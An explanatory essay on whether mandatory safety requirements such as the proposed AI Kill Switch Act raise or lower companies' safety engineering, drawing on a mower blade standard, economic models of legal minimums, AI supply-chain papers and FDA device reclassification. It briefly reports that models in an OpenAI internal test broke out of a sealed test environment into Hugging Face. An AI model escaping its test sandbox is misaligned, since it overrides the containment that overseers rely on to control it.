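# Whether mandatory safety requirements reduce or increase incentives for better safety engineering

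## The argument over required shutdown controls

Laws in many industries require companies to install particular safety controls, such as a guard over a blade or a button that stops a conveyor. Such a law sets a legal minimum, either a level of safety or a list of controls, for every company it covers. Companies also do safety engineering voluntarily, and a legal minimum could increase or reduce that work. It may force a careless company to do something it would have skipped, but it may also give a careful company a reason to do less than it otherwise would.

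In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models in one of its internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

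Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, argued against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He said regulation can create a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard that everyone just tries to meet". This could produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies do only what the government requires "as opposed to competing on safety".

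### Thierer's claim and the supporters' reply

Thierer's remark compresses a chain of three steps, and each can be tested separately:

1. Without the rule, companies would have done more than the rule asks, because they compete on safety.
2. The rule changes what a company gains from doing more, for example because customers start to take compliance as proof of safety and stop paying for anything better.
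3. Companies therefore do less.

The argument that required shutdown controls discourage better safety engineering fails if any of its steps is wrong. A rule cannot discourage work that nobody was going to do, and a company whose customers still pay for better controls has a reason to go beyond the required ones.

Thierer suggested that companies might settle for the minimum a rule requires, but the Reason article names no company that cut back its safety work after a rule took effect. Its main example is the commercial drone industry, where years of approvals and paperwork held American firms back while China took the market. That harm from regulation is different from companies settling for the minimum.

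There is some evidence for the first step of Thierer's argument. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, explained why some companies already ask AI vendors for shutdown terms in their contracts without being legally required to. They cannot control the vendor's system, so they want to be able to stop it. This is the kind of market pressure Thierer has in mind, but it also counts against his second step, because those customers would still fear the same losses after a federal rule. Bhargava said legislation sometimes sets "the minimum bar" and companies then look at where their own risk lies. She did not say how many vendors face such demands.

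The bill's supporters reply that the public cannot rely on a control that a company maintains only by choice. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, notes that developers currently have no duty to keep a working way to intervene. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called this a gap in the law. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, added that too many AI systems have "a gas pedal and no brake", while manufacturing plants, subways, power grids and even jet skis have kill switches.

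The absence of a legal duty to build shutdown controls does not prove that developers lack them. An episode from June 2026 gives better evidence of what one developer had built without such a duty. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The company could evidently take its models offline without a kill switch law, but it could not reliably block only foreign nationals.

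The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence for the supporters' case. The measure that failed was a sealed test environment that OpenAI had adopted voluntarily, rather than a shutdown control. Anadolu Agency also noted that the bill's emergency powers generally cover behaviour outside structured testing, so the incident might not have triggered them.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of required shutdown controls, said that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers their competitors can't. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build the switch without a mandate, which is the first step of Thierer's argument. Supporters of a mandate would then have to argue that some developers will misjudge that reward, or neglect the switch when a rival is about to release a model.

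Other supporters accept that the bill requires little. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said that more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Bill Gates, who is not reported to have promoted the bill, called a kill switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

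### Too low, a stopping point, or a backfire

The claim that a kill switch is not enough is different from the claim that requiring one does harm. Getting from the first to the second means assuming that companies will do only what the rule requires. An older rule requiring that a machine be stoppable helps distinguish these claims.

In 1979 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a standard for walk-behind power mowers. Its central provision required the blade to stop within three seconds after the operator let go of a control on the handle. Manufacturers and a consumer advocate challenged the standard in the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, and the resulting case, *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), produced a detailed public record.

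The consumer advocate, John Hayward, argued that the minimum was too low and that the blade should stop in two seconds or less. A small test with five subjects gave him some support. People who walked casually from the handle to the blade took 2.81 seconds on average, and people who hurried took 1.79, so a mower that met the rule could still injure someone in a hurry. The court agreed that the rule would not protect everyone, but held that the Commission could weigh the extra cost of a faster brake. Objections of this kind concern how strict a requirement is, and can be resolved by changing the limit.

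Even if every manufacturer barely met the requirement with a mower that stopped in 2.9 seconds, and none tried to build a one-second brake, the rule could still do a great deal of good. In its *Findings* (2013), which date from the original rule, the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that mower blades caused about 77,000 injuries a year and that the standard would prevent or lessen about 60,000 of them, assuming only that mowers complied.

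A safety requirement backfires if it leaves total safety lower than it would have been without the requirement. To show that this happened, one has to work out what manufacturers would have done without the rule. For blade brakes, the answer seems fairly clear, at least in the short run. The Commission found that most mowers would need an added brake to meet the three-second limit, so a company that did the bare minimum still improved on what it had been selling. The rule could still have backfired if it made manufacturers abandon something better they were already developing, or if they paid for the brake by neglecting another hazard in the machine.

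The same standard also required the shields around the blade to pass a strength test. This provision added less, because the industry already had a similar voluntary test and nearly every manufacturer complied with it.

If a shopper in 1985 had found that every mower stopped in 2.9 seconds, that would not have shown whether the rule had raised safety or held it down. Thierer's argument has the same problem. His "false baseline" describes companies that do only the minimum required, but a requirement backfires only if competition would have led those companies to build something safer without it.

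### Four ways to make a machine stoppable

The form of a rule affects how much room a company has to improve safety. Four policy instruments recur in the literature, and a legislature could apply any of them to the mower.

A design rule specifies the device or method. For a lawn mower, it might require every manufacturer to fit a certain type of brake-clutch, worked by a bar on the handle. A performance rule sets a result, such as stopping the blade within three seconds, and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. A management rule would instead require the manufacturer to study how hands and feet reach the blade, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and revise it as injuries occur. Liability imposes no engineering requirements in advance, but it gives manufacturers a reason to make mowers safer because they must pay for harm after it happens.

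Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish design, performance and management rules by the stage at which the government steps in. Design rules, which they call technology-based, apply to a company's actions, performance rules to the results, and management rules to the planning beforehand. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management rules leave decisions to the people who know most about the risks, and suit industries where companies differ widely and regulators find results hard to monitor.

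In their *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, classify rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they address one component of a problem or the whole problem. A required brake is a means aimed at one component, and a required stopping time is an end for that component. A required safety plan is a means aimed at the whole problem, and a general duty to avoid injuries is an end for the whole problem. Coglianese groups this general duty with liability in a presentation of the framework.

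The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) warns that people sometimes mistakenly call management rules "performance-based". A company can satisfy a management rule by writing and following a plan, without reaching any particular result.

Whether a rule regulates design or performance can also be disputed. The mower manufacturers told the Fifth Circuit that the three-second limit was really a design rule, since so few mechanisms could meet it. The court disagreed, because two existing mechanisms could pass, one that disconnects and brakes the blade and one that stops the engine, and manufacturers remained free to invent others. But the judges conceded that a performance requirement may be "quite design restrictive in its practical import". The law behind the standard required the Commission to prefer performance requirements wherever feasible,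 on the belief that design rules "freeze technology" and stifle research into better and cheaper methods. This concern is close to Thierer's but applies only to design rules.

Many rules prescribe some equipment and set only a performance limit for the rest. The federal rule for rubber mills, *Mills and calenders in the rubber and plastics industries* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the emergency trip device to be a bar that the operator's body presses, a rod or a cable, and limits how high the rod or cable may hang. It also limits how far the rolls may travel after someone trips the device. In FindLaw's text of the rule, the limit in inches is 1½ percent of the roll's surface speed in feet per minute, so a roll moving at 100 feet per minute must stop within 1½ inches. A mill owner may choose any brake that achieves this, but generally cannot replace the listed trip devices with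 a better one of a new type.

Liability usually applies alongside the other instruments. Thierer's second step therefore depends partly on whether a company that has met the rule must still pay for an injury, because that affects what the company gains from doing more than the rule requires.

### What to count as safety engineering

Researchers can use spending, patents, equipment adoption or accidents to judge whether companies do less safety engineering after a rule takes effect, but each of these measures can be misleading.

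Spending is a weak measure of safety engineering because it reflects effort more than results. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the blade controls would add between $13 and $19.50 to the price of a petrol mower with an electric starter, and $32.50 to one with a manual starter and a brake-clutch. Both mowers would have to meet the same three-second limit. In a study that measured safety by spending, the second mower would count as safer, and a cheaper brake would count as a decline.

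Patents record inventions, so they are a natural way to check whether technology froze as Congress feared, but they do not show whether anyone installed the inventions. A patent for a cheaper three-second brake also counts the same as one for a one-second brake, although only the faster brake goes beyond the minimum. Much safety work, such as testing, maintenance and training, rarely leads to a patent.

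When the law requires a device, counting the machines that carry it mostly measures compliance. Equipment that no rule requires is better evidence of extra effort. The count also doesn't show whether the device works. In the mower case, one manufacturer tested 19 mowers with five brake-clutch designs, and none ran successfully for the 250 hours suggested as a reliability test. The clutch manufacturer blamed engines that ran slower than its clutch was designed for, and other tests went better.

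Owners can also disable a safety device that works. Consumers and engineers told the Commission that people had removed shields that made their mowers hard to push. The Commission expected that owners would be tempted to disable blade controls too if they had to restart the engine by hand every time they let go, so it required mowers with only a manual starter to stop the blade without stopping the engine. Similarly, counting the AI developers that have a shutdown procedure would not show whether any of them had rehearsed it.

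Accident counts are the most direct measure of whether a safety rule works, and with 77,000 mower injuries a year, a change would be detectable. But the counts depend on how people behave as well as on engineering, and the Commission itself warned that users might become complacent with a safer mower. Small numbers are a more serious problem. The Fifth Circuit struck down a test of the mower's discharge chute because a study of 36 foot injuries had found only one at the chute, too few to support an inference.

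Catastrophes are even rarer. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* observes that a rule's effect is inherently difficult to assess when its main purpose is to prevent failures that are already rare. A chemical plant can go many years without an explosion even if its emergency shutdown system would have failed, so its accident record over those years doesn't show whether the system works.

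## How a legal minimum changes what a firm spends on safety

Serious accidents are often too rary to show what effect a safety rule has had, so economists also study such rules with models. Economists write down what a company gains and loses from safety work, then calculate what it would do with and without a legal minimum. The calculations show what has to be true for a rule to backfire, but they don't measure the size of any effect in a real industry.

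### One firm and one possible accident

Suppose a firm sells a machine that could cause one serious accident. The accident would do harm H, and the firm expects to bear only a share k of it, through damages, insurance premiums and lost customers. Victims and the public bear the rest. If the firm spends s on safety, the chance of the accident is exp(−s), so each extra unit of spending removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The firm chooses s to make its own expected cost as small as possible:

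s + kH·exp(−s)

The firm keeps spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected losses. It stops when kH·exp(−s) = 1, so it chooses s = ln(kH), where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected harm that remains, counting everyone's losses, is H·exp(−s). This equals 1/k at that level of spending, so a firm that expects to bear a smaller share of the harm leaves more of it.

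If H is 1,000 and k is 0.1, with all amounts in millions of dollars, the firm spends 4.6, which leaves a 1 percent chance of the accident and an expected harm of 10. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would spend 6.9 and leave an expected harm of 1. The usual economic argument for a legal minimum is based on this gap.

The effect of a minimum depends on how high it is and on whether k stays the same:

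| Legal minimum | Share of harm the firm bears (k) | Spending | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3 | about 50 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 6 | about 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 6 | about 2.5 |

A minimum of 3 has no effect by itself, because the firm already spends more than that. The strength test for mower shields was close to this case, since nearly every manufacturer already passed a similar test.

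The outcome changes if meeting the minimum also reduces k. That could happen because courts accept compliance as a defence, or because customers take compliance as proof of safety, as Thierer expects. If k falls to 0.01, the firm would choose to spend only 2.3. It must spend 3 by law, but expected harm is still five times what it was before the rule. If k falls only to 0.05, the firm still spends more than the law requires, but expected harm doubles. A rule can therefore increase expected harm even in an industry where every company spends more than the legal minimum.

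A minimum of 6 reduces expected harm to about 2.5, whatever the value of k. In this model, a rule cannot increase harm if it requires the firm to spend at least as much on safety as it would have spent anyway. A rule can increase harm only if its minimum is below that level and a second effect weakens some other reason to spend.

The effect of a minimum also depends on how many firms are careless. A careless firm that already expected to bear only a hundredth of the harm would spend 2.3 without a rule and leave an expected harm of 100. A minimum of 3 cuts that to about 50. If an industry has one careful firm and one careless firm, and both spend 3 under the rule, total expected harm falls from 110 to about 100. With two careful firms and one careless firm, it rises from 120 to about 150. Showing that the best companies already exceeded the minimum is therefore not enough to support Thierer's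 argument. With these numbers, the rule raises total harm only if more than about 56 percent of firms are careful.

The figures are invented, and in the model a million dollars of safety spending is equally useful wherever it goes. Real rules usually require a device or a result rather than a sum of money. A law that made the firm spend $6 million on a badly chosen device might reduce risk less than the $4.6 million the firm would have spent on what its own engineers recommended, particularly if the firm cut that work to pay for the device.

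### Effort moves to the tasks that inspectors check

Most companies face many hazards, and a rule usually covers only some of them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure the results of only some. If pay depends on the measured results, the employee works harder on those tasks and may neglect the others. For example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores have less reason to spend time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if some of the work is easy to measure.

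A regulator who can check only some of a firm's safety work may have the same effect. Suppose an engineering team has $6 million worth of time to divide between two hazards, each of which could do $500 million of harm. If the team spends $3 million on each, and spending reduces risk as in the earlier model, total expected harm is about $50 million. A new rule then requires the firm to spend $4 million on the first hazard, leaving $2 million for the second. Expected harm falls from $25 million to $9 million for the first hazard but rises from $25 million to $68 million for the second, so the total rises to about $77 million.

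In this case, the rule requires more than the firm was already doing about the first hazard, and the firm's liability has not been reduced. The rule still backfires because it sets no minimum for the second hazard, and the firm complies by taking time away from work on that hazard.

The example depends on the team staying the same size. A firm that could hire more engineers at the same cost would meet the new requirement and still spend 3 on the second hazard. Diversion is therefore most likely soon after a rule takes effect, or where qualified people are scarce. Work on one hazard can also make work on another cheaper. For example, if a rule requires detailed logs of a machine's behaviour, engineers may use them to find faults the rule doesn't cover.

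Holmström and Milgrom also suggested a remedy, which is to give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A company could do this by having one team handle compliance and protecting the budget of separate engineers who look for hazards that no rule covers.

### Competition between a safer and a less safe product

Thierer expects firms to stop competing on safety once a rule sets a minimum, but the best-known economic model of a minimum quality standard gives the opposite result.

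In that model, two firms each choose the quality of their product and then sell to customers who differ in how much they will pay for quality. If both sold equally good products, customers would buy the cheaper one, and the firms would undercut each other until little profit remained. One firm therefore sells a better product at a high price while its rival sells a worse one cheaply.

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, argued that when the law forces the weaker of two firms to improve its product, the two products become more alike and price competition intensifies. The better firm already meets the standard, but it raises its quality further to set its product apart. It cannot fully restore the quality gap, so prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every buyer chooses a better product than before. Ronnen noted that the case for a minimum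 is stronger for safety products, because they also benefit people other than the buyer.

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild minimum reduces total welfare in a model that changes one of Ronnen's assumptions. Firms compete by deciding how much to produce, and the market then sets the price, whereas Ronnen's firms set prices themselves.

*A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) explains how a minimum standard affects two firms that compete on quantity. Such firms face fairly weak competitive pressure even when their products are identical, because neither can take the whole market by charging slightly less. They therefore have less need to differ in quality, and the quality gap between their products is not especially wide to begin with. A minimum standard narrows that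 gap, but this does little to lower prices relative to quality. Both firms lose profit, and some customers stop buying or switch to the worse product. Buyers as a group still gain, but by less than the firms lose.

Valletti's assumption reverses the effect on welfare, but it does not make the better firm less safe. Napel and Oldehaver show that under quantity competition this firm still raises its quality, though only slightly, by at most 0.055 units for each unit the weaker firm has to add. Their welfare total counts only the firms' profits and the buyers' gains. If the quality is safety and it also protects bystanders, the benefit to them could outweigh the loss in that total.

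In Napel and Oldehaver's version, the better product starts out with about 2.8 times the quality of the worse one. The firm selling the worse product can no longer make a profit once the minimum exceeds roughly twice the quality it would have chosen on its own.

Pezzino, an economist at the University of Manchester, found that a legal minimum raises average quality when three firms compete on quantity, in contrast to earlier results for more than two firms competing on price. Total domestic welfare still fell if all three firms were domestic. Napel and Oldehaver add that a minimum can make it harder for firms to collude to restrict output, and that this benefit may outweigh the welfare loss that Valletti found.

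Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, also found that a minimum leads both firms to improve their products. But if the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker minimum and welfare falls. Companies may also hold back on safety if they fear that doing more will invite stricter rules.

Ronnen's result depends on customers recognising better quality and paying for it. This is reasonable for a visible feature, but a buyer usually cannot tell how well a shutdown system would work in an emergency. If buyers know only that every product meets the legal minimum, the better firm cannot set itself apart by being safer. The models therefore do not show whether customers keep paying for more safety after a rule takes effect, which is the second step of Thierer's argument.

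### Rules and a sense of duty

People sometimes do safety work because they think they should. A rule that weakens that motive could reduce their effort even if liability and competition stay the same.

The usual evidence for this comes from Israeli day-care centres. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how many parents collected their children late at ten private centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine and served as a comparison. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

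One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, that parents had not known before the fine what would happen if they were often late. Some may have feared that the centre would expel their child, and the small fine suggested that nothing worse would follow.

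In the spending model, a sense of duty acts like an increase in k, because the firm's managers care about some of the harm that the firm will not pay for. Suppose that duty contributed 0.04 of the original k of 0.1, and that a rule removed it, lowering k to 0.06. Spending would fall from 4.6 to 4.1, and expected harm would rise from 10 to about 17.

An engineering company is in a very different position from these parents, who were individuals dealing with staff they knew. A manufacturer has shareholders, insurers and competitors, and could face very large losses after an accident. The fine was also small and charged people for doing the wrong thing, whereas a legal minimum forbids it, usually with heavier penalties. Engineers may see a minimum as confirmation that the work is important, or they may treat safety as the legal department's job. The day-care study does not show which is more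 likely. Its most relevant finding may be that the change in behaviour outlasted the fine, which suggests that repealing a badly designed rule might not restore the effort people made before it.

### A weak minimum in an AI supply chain

Two recent papers apply similar reasoning to AI. In both, a provider trains a general-purpose model and other companies adapt it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A legislature can set a minimum for the provider, the other companies, or both.

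Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe this as a game between a provider and a specialist that adapts its model. In the simplest version, safety is the only feature of the product, and the game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The provider and the specialist agree how to divide the revenue.
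3. The provider builds the model and raises its safety from zero to a level b₀, at a cost of b₀².
4. The specialist raises safety further to b₁, at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)².
5. Customers buy the product. Revenue equals b₁, so a safer product earns more, and the two companies divide it as agreed.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

If the companies split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The provider contributes 0.25 for the same reason. The final product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

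Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already achieving. The provider can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work of reaching the minimum. The specialist stays in the market because its half of the revenue, 0.245, is slightly more than its costs of 0.240. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

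The provider could not have done this without the rule, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the provider would have lost revenue on a less safe product. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference.

A minimum can reduce safety by more than in this example. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone leads the provider to invest nothing, and the product ends up at the minimum. A minimum just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter from 0.5. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the provider earns more by investing as before, and a minimum above 0.5 raises safety.

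The formulas of Laufer and colleagues give the following outcomes for other rules, again with an even split:

| Minimum level of safety | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
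| 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict minimum for the specialist alone doubles the product's safety, but the provider contributes just enough to keep the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit. A minimum for the provider alone also improves safety, at the provider's expense. When both companies must meet a suitable minimum, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without any rule.

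The two companies need a law to reach an outcome they both prefer because neither can trust the other to carry out an agreement. Suppose they agree that the provider will raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist will then take it to 1. Once the provider has done its part, the specialist can increase its profit from 0.25 to 0.31 by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the provider with 0.13. The provider can foresee this, so it does not invest the larger amount. A legal minimum for both companies makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

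*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that the backfire does not require an even revenue split. As long as both companies receive some of the revenue, there is always a minimum for the specialist, slightly below the unregulated safety level, that makes the product less safe. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the specialist keeps more of the revenue. If the provider receives only a fifth, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5. In the paper's worked example, the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. A minimum of 0.49 then gives the provider about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist no profit, and safety again falls to 0.49. The paper's NeurIPS conference abstract replaces the bargaining with a revenue-sharing parameter and reports the same effect.

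Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. Weak minimums that fell mainly on the specialist could still backfire. In a further set of cases, the cost of safety depended on how much a company invested in performance. When improving the two together was cheaper and both companies faced a minimum, both exceeded the required safety level. This suggests that companies are less likely to stop at the minimum when the same engineering makes a product both safer and more useful.

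The rule does not change anyone's liability in this game. Firms invest in safety only because customers pay for it, and the rule weakens that incentive for the provider. The result also requires that customers accurately observe the final product's safety and that the regulator measure it on a single scale. Laufer and colleagues chose the cost and revenue figures for illustration and did not estimate them from AI companies' data.

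### Why a different market model finds no backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain, in which one provider serves several competing firms, and finds that a legal minimum for the downstream firms does not reduce anyone's investment in safety. The paper's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may also give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

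The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates an access fee with each downstream firm. Next, each firm decides how much additional safety training to pay for, and finally the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. Only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents.

Each firm has a target level of safety training, which Tsoy calculates as

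(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, A is how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of a unit of training, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. As in the spending model, a firm does more when accidents cost it more. The firm adds just enough to bring the provider's work up to the target, or nothing if the work already reaches it.

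This top-up is one reason Tsoy's result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues. In their game, the specialist adds the same amount whatever the provider has done, so if the provider does less, the product is less safe unless a legal minimum forces the specialist to compensate. In Tsoy's model, firms compensate without a legal minimum. If their target is 10, they add 6 when the provider's work is worth 4, and 8 when it is worth 2. A legal minimum of 9 would change nothing for either company.

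The provider's incentive to invest also depends on when its payment is set. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider and the specialist agree how to divide the revenue before the provider invests, so the provider does not pay for the extra work it leaves to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing. A firm that expects to spend a lot on additional training will pay less for access, which gives the provider a reason to keep investing. If the legal minimum is above the firms' target, the firms spend more to reach it and the provider invests at least as much as before.

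Tsoy assumes that meeting the minimum does not reduce what accidents cost the firms. If courts or customers became more forgiving of firms that complied, b and the target would both fall. A minimum below the old target could then backfire in the same way as in the spending model.

In Tsoy's model, competition both encourages and discourages spending on safety. Firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But competition also reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for. Adding more firms lowers each firm's safety target. As their products become more alike, the target first falls and then rises. The provider of the AI model may invest too little, because its work benefits every downstream firm and it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. It invests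 more when it charges a subscription than when it charges per unit of text processed.

Tsoy considers several measures a regulator could take apart from a downstream minimum:

- Audits that hold the provider's model to a minimum do not reduce the total amount of safety training, though a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.
- Larger fines for accidents increase safety investment. They also reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI.
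- Subsidies increase both investment and profits but cost public money. If the downstream firms are already paying for some training, a subsidy to them raises the total. If the provider does all the work, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

He also examines liability for the provider. Moving part of the existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider changes only the access fee, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability can raise safety investment if training prevents most accidents. If many accidents would happen anyway, the new liability may mainly make the business less profitable, and investment could fall.

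Tsoy's model covers relatively small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so its results do not apply directly to a law about shutting down the most powerful AI systems. Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy did not test his model on company data.

Both AI papers also assume that companies obey the minimum, but real companies often don't. The article *Minimum quality standard regulation* cites findings that about 20 percent of child care centres broke rules such as limits on group size, often by a wide margin. Another estimate, based on California cost reports, is that 27 percent of nursing homes failed to meet minimum staffing levels by 2003.

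In Laufer and colleagues' game, a minimum backfires more when some specialists ignore it. The earlier example had an even split and a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist. If one specialist in five ignores that minimum, the provider cannot tell in advance which ones will comply, so it contributes a little, 0.05 instead of the original 0.25. Specialists who comply bring their products up to 0.49. The others add their usual 0.25 and stop at 0.30, which lowers average safety to about 0.45.

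## Medical devices: government approval and the threat of lawsuits

In the models, a legal minimum can make products less safe if compliance also protects a company from the cost of accidents. Researchers can test this with data on medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, which differ in what a manufacturer must show before sale and in how easily injured patients can sue. The agency sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, so researchers can compare what manufacturers did before and after.

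### The three device classes

Congress extended the FDA's oversight to medical devices in 1976. The agency divides them into narrow types, so soft contact lenses for daily wear are one type and soft lenses for extended wear are another. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, an economic study of how FDA rules affect device makers, describes the classes as follows:

| Class | Share of device types | What a manufacturer usually does before sale | Average cost of FDA requirements |
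|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | 41% | Registers its facility | Small |
| II, moderate risk | 56% | Shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | $24 million |
| III, high risk | 2% | Proves safety and effectiveness with clinical evidence | $75 million |

The cost figures come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, so they may not hold for large manufacturers.

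In the Class II process, known as 510(k) clearance, the FDA compares a new device with an older one. This process delays a product by ten months on average, and the Institute of Medicine criticised it in 2011 as insufficient to assure safety. In the Class III process, called premarket approval, the FDA examines the device itself, which takes much longer. New kinds of device generally start in Class III, because nobody yet knows how they fail. As evidence builds up, the FDA may decide that lighter requirements are enough.

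### How approval affects lawsuits

Americans injured by a product normally sue under state law. Federal law sometimes overrides these claims, which is called preemption. Where it applies, preemption is a particularly strong compliance defence, because a manufacturer that has satisfied the FDA may not have to pay for the harm its device causes.

Two Supreme Court cases largely determine which devices are protected from lawsuits. Before 1996, courts often protected Class II devices as well as Class III devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed most claims over devices that the FDA had cleared by comparison with an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval bars many state claims. The distinction roughly follows what the FDA has checked, since resemblance to an older product is weaker evidence of safety than a clinical trial.

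Manufacturers of some Class II devices still have protection, mainly where the FDA has written specific requirements, called special controls, for that type of device. Rogers gives the example of *Kelsey v. Alcon Laboratories* (2019), in which a Utah court barred a claim that a contact lens disinfectant had failed to prevent a severe eye infection. Manufacturers of Class I devices have no such defence.

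Liability costs device makers up to 3.8 percent of annual revenue by one estimate, and Dow Corning's settlement over breast implants came to $3.2 billion in 2023 dollars. A manufacturer that loses its compliance defence could therefore have a strong reason to make its products safer.

### What Rogers compared

Rogers studied two kinds of reclassification. In the first, the FDA moved 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He excluded moves requested by manufacturers from the main analysis. Patent filings for the devices in those requests jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that companies asked for a change when they already had something to gain from it.

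The other kind of reclassification moved low-risk devices, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. This removed the 510(k) requirement and, in Rogers's account, the legal protection that came with it.

To estimate the effect of a move, Rogers used a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = change in reclassified devices − change in comparison devices

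If patents for a reclassified device rose by 15 a year and patents for similar devices rose by 5, the estimated effect would be 10. The result is only as good as the comparison, so Rogers used three groups:

- His preferred group consists of types that the FDA never reclassified but that had similar figures over the previous five years.
- Another group treats similar conditions and carries similar risks. Daily-wear lenses, for example, are compared with extended-wear lenses.
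- The last group consists of types that the FDA reclassified only later.

He combined FDA records with about 1.2 million patents, insurance claims, and 9.7 million reports in the FDA's database of device problems. The safety analysis uses reports from 1992 to 2019 and focuses on deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events.

### More new devices, and mixed results on safety

The table shows the main results, measured against Rogers's preferred comparison group. All figures are per device type per year, with standard errors in brackets. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a change of more than about twice its standard error.

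| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 (5.0) | 16.5 | +10.4 (7.4) |
| New firms patenting | 3.9 | +6.4 (2.2) | 7.5 | +5.4 (2.0) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 (0.8) | No data | No data |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 (1.2) | 0.14 | −1.8 (0.8) |
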